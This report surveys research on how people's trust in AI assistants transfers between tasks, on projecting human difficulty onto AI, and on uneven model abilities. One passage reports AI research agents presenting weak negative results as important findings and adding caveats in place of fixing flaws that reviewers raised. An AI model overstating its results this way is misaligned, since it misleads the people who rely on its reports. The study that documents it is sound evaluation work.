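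2. It reduces the 50 numbers to three, which give the task a position in space. It learns from participants' ratings how to place the tasks so that its predictions are as accurate as possible.
3. It calculates the similarity of two tasks from the distance between them, as e^(−distance²). Similarity is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart.
4. When the robot succeeds or fails at a task, the program changes its prediction of trust in every task, by an amount that shrinks with distance.

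The full model deals with successes and failures, which makes the last step complicated. If the result is a score instead, the change after one observation has a simple formula:

change in trust in task B = similarity of A and B ÷ (variance of A + noise) × surprise on A

The variance of A measures how unsure the person was about the machine's ability at task A. The noise is how much a single result depends on luck, and the surprise is the result minus what the person expected.

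Suppose the student expects her chatbot to score 60 out of 100 for correcting an essay, but it scores 90, a surprise of 30 points. Let the variance be 1 and the noise 0.5. The distances below are invented.

| Task | Distance from the essay | Similarity | Change in her trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting another essay | 0 | 1 | 1 ÷ 1.5 × 30 = 20 |
| Correcting a cover letter | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 ÷ 1.5 × 30 = about 16 |
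| Planning a day out | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 ÷ 1.5 × 30 = about 2 |

In this model, her trust in day plans rises by about a tenth as much as her trust in essay corrections, because the similarity of the two tasks is about a tenth. If the chatbot kept scoring 90 on essay after essay, luck would matter less and less, and her trust in its corrections would approach 90. But her trust in its day plans would rise by only about 3 points in total, so even a long record of good corrections can't create much trust in a task this different.

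By the rough estimate given earlier, 1.6 points carried over for every 10 in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, which would correspond to a similarity of 0.16 between the grammar, travel and picture tasks. They did not vary how similar the tasks were, so their data can't show whether carryover shrinks as tasks become less similar.

Soh and colleagues tested their model by hiding some of the ratings and predicting them, and compared it with a model that gives each person a single level of trust for all tasks. When they hid the ratings for one task at a time, the average error on a 0-to-1 scale was 0.174 with distances and 0.195 without them for household tasks, and 0.207 with distances and 0.222 without them for driving. When they hid all of a person's ratings, distances helped slightly with household tasks and not at all with driving.

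Predictions improved further when the researchers gave the model a few imaginary past successes and failures to represent people's prior experience. The error in predicting new people's trust in the car fell from 0.208 to 0.176. People's expectations before the demonstrations therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as the similarity of the tasks.

### From a spaceship to a warehouse

Prior expectations may also explain why a later set of experiments found almost no carryover. In *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024), 26 people worked with a robot on a virtual spaceship, where it repaired damaged tubes on command for three minutes. They then moved to a virtual warehouse and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted the same robot with ten new tasks. Another 25 people saw the robot only in the warehouse, where it stood still.

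The groups' ratings were nearly the same, with a median of 3.4 for people who had worked with the robot and 3.3 for those who had not. Three of the warehouse tasks resembled something the robot had done on the spaceship, but people who had worked with it clearly trusted it more on only one of them, fixing broken equipment (3.5 against 2). Law and colleagues point out that people on the spaceship had seen a welding tool come out of the robot's body. These people may have trusted the robot to fix things because they knew about the tool rather than because the robot had worked well.

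Law and colleagues suggested that people assume by default that robots work, so a robot that did its job would not have changed anyone's mind. To test this, they had another 29 people train with a faulty robot. It misheard an instruction, failed to recognise a damaged tube, got its welder stuck and announced a repair it had already finished. Average trust in the warehouse was still about the same, at 3.35. Even the faulty robot got a median of 3 for fixing equipment, higher than the robot people had never seen at work, which fits the explanation based on the welder.

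The researchers concluded that when people meet a robot in a new place, their default assumptions may outweigh their experience. People might suppose, for example, that nobody would put a robot in a warehouse unless it could do warehouse work. In Soh and colleagues' model, a strong default is like having many imaginary past observations, so a few real ones hardly change it.

But the faults may have been too mild to test this. The robot recovered from each one during the training, then worked normally for the three minutes of the main task. Law and colleagues did not ask people how much they trusted the robot on the spaceship. If the faults did not lower trust at that stage, people had no distrust to carry into the warehouse. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiments could also have missed a moderate effect.

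In a third study, 52 people watched videos of the robot doing warehouse tasks. After each video they rated their trust in it for a different task, and at the end they rated how similar the tasks were. Overall, similarity and trust were unrelated. Trust rose with similarity for 12 people, fell with it for 23, and showed no relation to it for the other 17. Law and colleagues take this as evidence that people differ greatly in how they generalise. However, they had only four pairs of tasks for each person, so chance alone would produce many rising and falling patterns. They also measured how much people trusted the robot with each new task, not how much the video had changed their trust.

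### Similar in what way?

A single measure of distance between two tasks can hide different kinds of similarity. Soh and colleagues' model was given data showing that the household robot had steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon. It then predicted high trust, 0.83 out of 1, in the robot's ability to "navigate to the moon", based only on the phrase's resemblance to the words for crossing a room.

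Two tasks can also be similar in one respect and different in another. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with such tasks. Participants first saw how well a simulated drone found targets in bad weather. They then judged it on mapping, which needed the same skill in bad weather, and on fighting fires, which needed a different skill but involved the same choice between safe and risky options. Among the 200 people who believed they were working with a robot, ratings of the drone's ability differed from those for the first task by 14 points out of 100 for mapping and 17 for firefighting. Ratings of its appetite for risk differed by 22 points for mapping and 16 for firefighting. The gaps between mapping and firefighting are small, but they suggest that people carried over their views of the drone's skill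 and its appetite for risk separately.

Similarly, a user who finds a chatbot cautious about medicine may expect it to be cautious about law too, without assuming that it knows as much about law as about medicine.

Requests to a chatbot can be similar in topic, in the form of the answer or in the skill they require. Suppose the chatbot has just given the student a good plan for a day in Lisbon. A question about the city's history has the same topic. A timeline of the first Moon landing has the same form, a list of times and events. Seating wedding guests so that no feuding relatives share a table takes a similar skill, because both tasks require the chatbot to satisfy several conditions at once. The student may see the history question as most similar to the plan, although it might depend the least on the chatbot's ability to plan.

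It is hard to tell from the robot experiments which kind of similarity matters most to people, because tasks such as picking up a bottle and picking up a can can involve similar objects and movements and the same skill. In the bilingual writing experiment, both advertisements were for the same charity and only the language changed. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) note in *Mind the Gap!* that users might find it easier to treat two languages separately if the assistant's quality differed more sharply between them. If so, how separate two tasks seem would depend on the assistant's performance as well as on the tasks themselves.

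### A direct test with language models

The closest study with language models is *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), which collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 standard tests. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another and could revise their estimate.

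For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. This is consistent with the carryover that Biswas and colleagues found, because their participants saw ten answers on each task instead of one. A single answer to a dissimilar question may change trust too little for people to report it.

Vafa and colleagues then looked for pairs that did change people's estimates and trained programs to recognise them. They scored each program by how often it ranked a pair that changed people's estimates above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. A program given only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same test raised the score to 0.69, and a program given the text of the questions scored 0.81. People therefore seem to generalise more within a subject, but they also respond to details that the subject label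 doesn't capture. The study can't separate topic from skill, since two chemistry questions usually share both. It also provides little evidence about the effect of the answer's form, because most questions called for a short answer or a choice from a list.

The study does offer some evidence that failures affect trust across more tasks than successes do. For random pairs of questions, the best program predicted an average 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one. These figures measure how often people changed their minds, not by how much, and the gap may exist because wrong answers were more surprising.

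Tasks that look similar to a user may also differ in difficulty for the model. In one example, people learned that a model had correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several players swapped places. They became more confident that it could solve another puzzle with the same three players and almost the same wording. Llama-2, an older model from Meta, solved the first puzzle but got the second wrong.

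## Do people expect AI to find hard what people find hard?

People mostly do expect AI to find hard what people find hard. In experiments with mathematics problems, they expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that people find harder, although the version they were judging did about equally well on easy and hard ones. They also lost more confidence in it after a mistake on an easy problem than after one on a hard problem. So how much trust carries over from one task to another may depend on how difficult the first task looks, as well as on how similar the two are. Whether this expectation misleads people depends on the model. Language models usually make more mistakes on questions that people find hard, but they also get some very easy ones wrong.

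### Why an easy mistake counts for more

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. They suggest that people think performance in a subject comes from a single ability, so that a strong candidate does better than a weak one on every question, and a hard question is harder for everyone. Examiners make much the same assumption when they score school tests. People then assume that what is hard for a person is also hard for an AI.

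If there is a single ability, some results reveal much more about it than others. Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong pupils get a certain easy question right 98% of the time, and weak pupils 80%. On a certain hard question, the figures are 70% and 20%. The teacher asks one of these, then estimates the pupil's chances on a question of medium difficulty, which strong pupils get right 90% of the time and weak pupils 50%.

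| What the pupil does | Chance that she is strong | Her chance on the medium question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 70% |
| Gets the easy question wrong | 9% | 54% |
| Gets the hard question wrong | 27% | 61% |
| Gets the easy question right | 55% | 72% |
| Gets the hard question right | 78% | 81% |

Only 2% of strong pupils get the easy question wrong, compared with 20% of weak ones, so a pupil who does so has a 2 in 22 chance of being strong. Plenty of strong pupils get the hard question wrong, so that mistake lowers the teacher's estimate less. (The paper's formal condition for failures has an inequality the wrong way round, but the standard models of exam performance that it draws on do behave like the table.)

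The same reasoning can go wrong with a chatbot. Suppose a strong chatbot gets 90% of questions right and a weak one 50%, however hard people find them. A mistake on either the easy or the hard question should then lower the estimate for the medium question from 70% to 57%. A teacher who used the pupils' figures would lower it to 54% after the easy mistake, but only to 61% after the hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux allow for people who project only partly:

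perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

Someone with a λ of 1 judges the AI entirely by human standards, and someone with a λ of 0 knows which tasks are actually hard for it.

### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, using about 40 answers per problem. The adults got 67% right on average, while the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, got 82% right. ChatGPT failed roughly one problem in five at every level of difficulty, so how hard people found a problem did not help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

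In December 2023, 911 people each tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person. Neither group heard about the other, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty. Participants earned money for accurate estimates.

When 10% more people failed a problem, participants rated a person's chance of solving it about 6.6 points lower and ChatGPT's 3.2 points lower. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the problems that were easiest for people and 65% on the hardest, but it was right about 80% of the time on both.

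The slope might be gentler for ChatGPT because participants projected only partly, or because they thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than people are and expected a very good candidate to lose less on hard problems. Dreyfuss and Raux checked the second explanation by looking at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. These participants' estimates for people fell by 3.5 points for every 10, almost the same as the estimates for ChatGPT.

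The experiment then tested how one result changed people's estimates. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chances of solving a hard problem, learned whether it had solved a different problem that was either very easy or very hard, and gave a new estimate. In all, 386 people saw a success and 425 saw a failure. Based on the published results, a success on a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

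The difference after failures is smaller, but it is better evidence of projection. Participants were always estimating ChatGPT's chances on a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem may have raised their estimates more partly because the two problems were similar. But a failure on an easy problem lowered their estimates more than a failure on a hard one, even though similarity should have had the opposite effect.

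Projection might also explain some of the carryover that Biswas and colleagues found, if participants thought the grammar items were easy. The experiment could not test this.

### All or nothing

Someone who believes that a single ability determines performance on both easy and hard problems, and sees an AI beat people at hard ones, will conclude that it must beat them at easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a person who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI ends up using it for both of two kinds of problem or for neither, even when using it for only one would be best.

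In a test of this prediction, 117 participants chose between an AI and a random person to solve each of 60 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. After each choice, they saw whether the one they chose had solved the problem. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then decided who would do ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, with an expected score of 14.4 out of 20, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for people alone.

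Fifty-nine participants used an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and typed out sample answers on the screen. The other 58 used the same AI under the name "black box", with no human features. More of Morgan's users gave the AI all 20 problems (34%, compared with 15% of the black box's users), and fewer chose the best plan (55%, compared with 73%).

Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that human-like features make people project more. Their evidence supports this: participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy on easy and hard problems were more closely related for Morgan than for the black box. By the end, black box users' estimates for easy problems were no longer related to their estimates for hard ones.

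The black box also lowered people's initial opinion of the AI, but adjusting for that hardly changed the gap in how many handed over everything. An earlier run with 309 people found a similar gap, but the black box did not lead more of them to the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second run because they think participants in the earlier one misjudged which problems people would find hard.

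Even among Morgan's users, more than half chose the plan that complete projection rules out. With full feedback on 60 problems, most people could learn that this AI was no better at easy problems than at hard ones. But users of a real chatbot are told about far fewer of its mistakes.

### Strange answers about car seats

People also seem to judge a mistake by whether a person could have made it. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer that the website's staff have checked, so its typical mistake is to give a sound answer to a different question. If a user asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about whether to install the seat in the front or the back is as useless as one about brands of baby food, but the baby food answer is much stranger because a person might misread the question the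 first way.

The researchers found pairs of real conversations in which users had asked Dewey the same thing. Parents rated both answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as a much more understandable mistake. The researchers then showed five conversations to 905 parents and expectant parents. The first three answers were good and the last two were useless. The useless answers shown to 451 people were understandable mistakes, and those shown to the other 454 were strange ones.

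The strange answers lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could take a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen strange mistakes, 39% chose Dewey's link, compared with 49% of the others (p = 0.005). In the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it, only about six people and 15 people.

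Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the strange answers should not have counted more heavily against Dewey, because its matching program has its own way of measuring how similar texts are and most of its answers are very useful. But participants had seen only five answers, so they might reasonably have thought that a program that confuses car seats with baby food has worse problems than one that confuses two questions about car seats. The experiment also covered only parenting advice, so it does not show that a strange answer there would lower trust in a chatbot's help with other tasks, such as filling in a tax form.

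### When easy mistakes made little difference

A more recent experiment found that people would pay about as much to use an AI that had failed on easy tasks as one that had failed on hard tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. The tool got one, three or five wrong, and its mistakes were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, knowing that each success would earn them 50 cents.

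Bids averaged 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. They averaged 23 cents after mistakes on simple diagrams and 25 after mistakes on complex ones. That difference was about one cent before rounding and could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger difference. They cite an earlier study by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people judged a program less accurate when it made its errors on tasks described as easy.

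The experiment could have missed a modest effect. Allowing for sampling error, mistakes on simple diagrams might have lowered bids by about three cents more than mistakes on complex ones, which is as much as two extra mistakes lowered them. People who had seen the AI fail on simple diagrams also became slightly less positive about statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". That result is significant only on a one-sided test, which tests only for a difference in the expected direction.

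The tool's weakness was also unusually easy to spot, because participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, with all the mistakes at one end, and then read a summary. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI that fails at simple tasks if they can tell where it will fail. If so, someone who had learned the pattern might bid little for simple diagrams and a lot for complex ones. The published averages combine bids for both kinds of diagram, so they can't show whether participants did this.

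Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five mistakes on simple diagrams did lower bids more than five on complex ones. People who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result would make sense if people judged AI less by human standards once they knew more about it.

### The human generalization function

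Vafa and colleagues study these inferences without assuming that people base them on difficulty. Their human generalization function takes an AI's answer to one question and returns a person's updated estimate of the chance that the AI will answer another correctly. The judgements described earlier drew on a pool of 16,347 questions from 57 academic and professional subjects, including law, medicine and chemistry, and from 22 sets of puzzles that test designers had chosen because language models did poorly on them.

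The researchers collected the judgements in stages. After each stage, they trained a program on the answers so far and used it to pick pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. They then tested their programs on 492 new pairs, each judged by at least eight people. BERT, a small language model from 2018 that they had trained on the previous judgements, got the best score, the 0.81 mentioned earlier. GPT-4, which saw only ten examples, scored 0.64.

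Some of the judgements look like projection. BERT predicted that seeing a model answer a basic question about colour correctly would not change people's minds about whether it could answer a complex chemistry question, but that seeing it get the colour question wrong might. One participant explained a change of estimate by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". Vafa and colleagues offer such examples only as illustrations and did not measure how hard people find each question.

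They also ran a small test of whether this way of generalising works better for people than for language models. It used 585 pairs of questions, drawn from high-school chemistry and short logic puzzles. Participants knew that each answer came from either a person or an AI, but not which. Their predictions were correct more often when a person was answering, both when they were confident that the next answer would be right and when they expected it to be wrong.

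Participants did not know whether a person or a machine was answering, so they could not have used a different rule for each. The result therefore suggests that their rule fits people better than machines, which would make sense if they had learned it from people. The study used two kinds of question and 15 human test-takers, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

### How a more capable model could do worse

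A more capable model may also lead people to use it for things it can't do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second model is better, but people who see it solve advanced calculus will assume that it can do basic calculus too.

Suppose someone has 100 questions of each type. With the arithmetic model, she asks only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. With the better model, she asks all 300 and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth £1 and a wrong one costs her 10p, the better model earns her £190 instead of £100. If a wrong answer costs £10, the better model loses her £800.

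To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared eight of them with BERT's predictions of what people would believe. A model scored higher when people were predicted to trust its right answers and doubt its wrong ones, with the weight on wrong answers depending on how cautious the user is. For someone who relies on a model whenever she thinks it has at least a 50% chance of being right, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. For someone who insists on 99%, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392.

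The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small. At the 99% level, nearly all the weight is on wrong answers, so people would have had about 62% confidence on average in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% in Alpaca's. The score also doesn't account for how many wrong answers there are. If GPT-4 got 10 questions in 100 wrong, Alpaca got 60 wrong, and people relied on each answer in proportion to their confidence in it, they would accept about six wrong answers from GPT-4 and about 37 from Alpaca.

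The comparison shows that people would have been no better at doubting the strongest model's mistakes than the weakest model's. A stronger model gets more questions right, and each right answer can raise people's confidence in its answers to related questions, including ones it will get wrong.

### Do models fail where people fail?

How hard people find a task predicted the errors of older language models fairly well, but not well enough to rely on. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, the best of which was GPT-4. The models added numbers, unscrambled words, named the largest city near a given place, answered science questions and reformatted information. The researchers scored each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on people's estimates of how likely an average person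 was to fail it.

Nearly all the models did worse as items became harder for people. But they could almost never be trusted not to fail, even on the easiest items. The main exception was GPT-4, which answered science questions nearly perfectly up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 did better than the previous version of ChatGPT mainly on medium and hard items. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that people start to use as a calculator because it can add 50-digit numbers, but that then gets 3913 + 92 wrong.

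These results differ from those of Dreyfuss and Raux, who found no relation between human difficulty and ChatGPT's errors. One reason may be that they used school mathematics problems, which cover a narrower range of difficulty than sums running from single digits to 100 digits. A model that fails one in five problems at every school level may still fail nearly all harder problems.

Comparisons published since then have mostly found moderate agreement between what people and models find hard. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, which covered more than 6,000 questions, the correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.32 in one exam and 0.33 in the other. In *RIDE* (2025), models tended to solve mathematics problems less often when people rated them harder, with a correlation of −0.52. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation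 of 0.47 between people's scores and GPT-5's across 19 combinations of task and language. With so few combinations, the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to about 0.75.

A correlation of 0.33 is a weak guide for a user. If she took a question from the half that students find harder, it would also be in the half that models find harder about 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. At 0.52, the figure would be about 67%. (Both assume that difficulty roughly follows a bell curve.)

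How closely models' difficulties match people's also depends on the kind of model. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested models on computer code deliberately made hard to read. Four fairly small reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, tended to fail where people failed, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. For models trained mainly to write code or follow instructions, the correlation was close to zero. The reasoning model whose errors were most like people's was not the most accurate.

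"Difficulty" can also mean different things. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) examined how well models mark short written answers, and found that the questions human markers disagreed on were not reliably the ones models marked badly. Markers may disagree because a question is vague, while a model may mark an answer wrongly because of a child's spelling. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested how well models predict which exam questions students will find hard, rather than which questions the models themselves get wrong. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the true difficulty at only 0.34, below the 0.44 of the older GPT-4.1.

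The scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 are out of date, and so are the mistakes that made people's expectations of them wrong. The evidence on how people reason depends less on those models. In the experiments with 60 mathematics problems and with diagrams, the researchers set the AI's success rates themselves, so newer models do not make the results obsolete. People's habits may still change as they get used to chatbots, so Vafa and colleagues recommend collecting people's judgements repeatedly.

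Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a mistake in itself. Someone who knows little about how an AI works can use what she knows about people to draw conclusions from very few answers. How well this works depends on whether the model's accuracy falls with human difficulty at about the rate she expects. In 2023, participants expected ChatGPT's accuracy to fall by about 3 points for every 10 points of human difficulty. That was wrong for GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, where accuracy hardly fell.

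## How uneven are the abilities of current assistants?

Assistants released in late 2026 are still much better at some kinds of work than at others. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, got nearly every problem right on a test of research-level mathematics but scored only 41% on a test of business tasks. Even so, a model that beats another on one test usually beats it on most others. New versions arrive every few weeks and don't improve every ability equally.

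### The consultants and the frontier

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group and reported the results in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), which first circulated as a working paper. They used "frontier" for the line between what an AI can and cannot do, and called it jagged because two tasks that look about equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it.

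In one experiment, consultants were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts. Some did 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, all part of creating a product and bringing it to market. Compared with consultants working without AI, those who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved on their earlier scores by 43%, and the rest by 17%.

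Other consultants got a business case that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong. To solve it, they had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with information from interviews. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 84.5% of answers were correct without AI, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with it. On average, the share of correct answers was about 19 percentage points lower with GPT-4.

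The experiment shows that an assistant can make skilled people worse at a task it does badly, but it didn't measure how common such tasks were. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, recalled in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* (One Useful Thing) that the team had trouble finding a task that consultants would reliably solve and GPT-4 would fail. The team eventually found one for which GPT-4 gave a wrong but convincing answer. The drop in performance is also not evidence that trust carried over from one task to another, because different consultants did the two kinds of work.

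### One model's scores

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's results on several dozen tests. The table gives seven of them, alongside the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
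| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific research on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| HealthBench Professional | Medicine | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| GeneBench Pro | Genetics | 32.3% | 37.1% |

The percentages in the last column come from different tests and are not on a common scale, so 98 for mathematics and 37 for genetics can't be read as a capability profile like the one invented for the student's chatbot. The makers of each test decide how hard its questions are, and could have raised every model's score by choosing easier ones. A model that scores 37% on very hard genetics problems could still answer nearly all of a student's genetics questions correctly.

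Tests also give credit in different ways. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the next version of Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet test correctly on all five attempts. Its share of correct answers across all attempts could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the remaining questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. The same report describes a legal test whose main measure gives zero to any piece of work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, however good the rest is.

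A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its task, manages what it can remember and carries out its actions. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way around unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, recorded 62.7% for Astra with its standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's system. OpenAI announced the higher figure, and says its harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance and does not specifically target the test.

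The standard harness allows a fairer comparison between Astra and other companies' models. The higher score may better reflect what a customer gets, but only if the product she uses has the same settings. OpenAI notes that output in its tests may differ slightly from ChatGPT's, and it reports each model's best score at any level of effort. It also ran its hacking tests without the safeguards that apply to customers. Astra scored 100% on one of these tests, but the released version refuses to write such attacks.

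### Good engineering, poor research

Comparing a model with people on the same work avoids some of these problems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of such comparisons, concludes that AI has overtaken human experts on many bounded tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results. People are still better at working reliably over long periods, judging how likely they are to be right and producing genuinely new ideas.

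A single project can involve both kinds of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenClaw, the software from the email study described earlier. They had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

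The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to the original authors' own. They tested their ideas on small datasets that they picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They stopped with hours left and less than half of the $3,000 spent, although their papers did not meet the agents' own standard for success.

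The agents had also sent their drafts through dozens of rounds of review by AI reviewers, which never accepted them. Those reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The software was thus far better at finding flaws in a study than at designing a better one. A researcher who had checked only the agents' code would have had little reason to expect such bad papers.

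Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, and the model failed in nearly all the same ways. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and its system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a similar weakness. According to passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 27 of 32 participants in one exercise said they could not have finished their task in 16 hours without the model. But no report from the exercise has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic considers the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data by computer, but poor at judging how new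 an idea is and which technical details matter.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the gaps in assistants' abilities are becoming harder to describe. He considers Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He writes that its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact.

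That does not seem to be true of every leading model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days after Fable 5.2, on factual questions from many fields. The model had the second-highest accuracy, behind Fable 5.2, but was poor at recognising what it did not know. Its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, was 59%. If it knew the answers to 70 out of 100 questions, it would answer about 18 of the other 30 incorrectly and admit ignorance on about 12.

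### Why abilities can be related and still uneven

Several studies have found that a model's scores on different tests are closely related. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that among 591 models, those that did well on one of 12 tests tended to do well on the others. The scores fitted a general factor, a single level of ability that helps predict a model's result on every test. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people's scores on intelligence tests.

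Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one dimension accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in standard test scores among publicly available models. The research organisation Epoch AI similarly estimates a single level of ability for each model, and a difficulty for each test, in its Capabilities Index. Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that the most important pattern after general capability separated models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from those with the opposite strengths. Epoch called this pattern "Claudiness" because Claude models were the clearest example of the first type.

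The launch results for Astra are consistent with this. It scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on every ability test for which OpenAI published both scores, more than 30 of them. OpenAI chose which tests to publish, so this is weaker evidence than the independent studies.

A strong general factor may seem to rule out a jagged profile, but it describes differences between models, while jaggedness is about differences between one model's tasks. A simple formula separates them:

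model's score on a test = average score on that test + (weight of the test × model's general ability) + remainder

The average is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect how closely the scores on two tests are related. The remainder is how much better or worse a model does on that test than its general ability predicts. In the invented figures below, the third version of the student's chatbot has the same abilities as at the start of this report.

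| Version | Grammar | Photographs | Day plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 45 | 10 |
| Second | 85 | 65 | 20 |
| Third | 95 | 85 | 30 |

Scores on any two of these tasks have a correlation of 1, and one general factor explains all the differences between the versions. But every version is 65 points better at grammar than at day plans. If the student knew that the third version was best at grammar, she could correctly infer that it was also best at day plans, though it still gets most day plans wrong.

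The general factor also looks stronger when researchers compare very different models. Suppose that across hundreds of models, from the weakest to the strongest, general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points and everything else that affects scores has a standard deviation of 5. The variances are 400 and 25, so general ability accounts for 94% of the variation. Among a few leading models whose general ability has a standard deviation of only 5 points, it accounts for half. Someone choosing between current assistants is comparing models that are similar in general ability, so each assistant's particular strengths matter more than studies of hundreds of models suggest.

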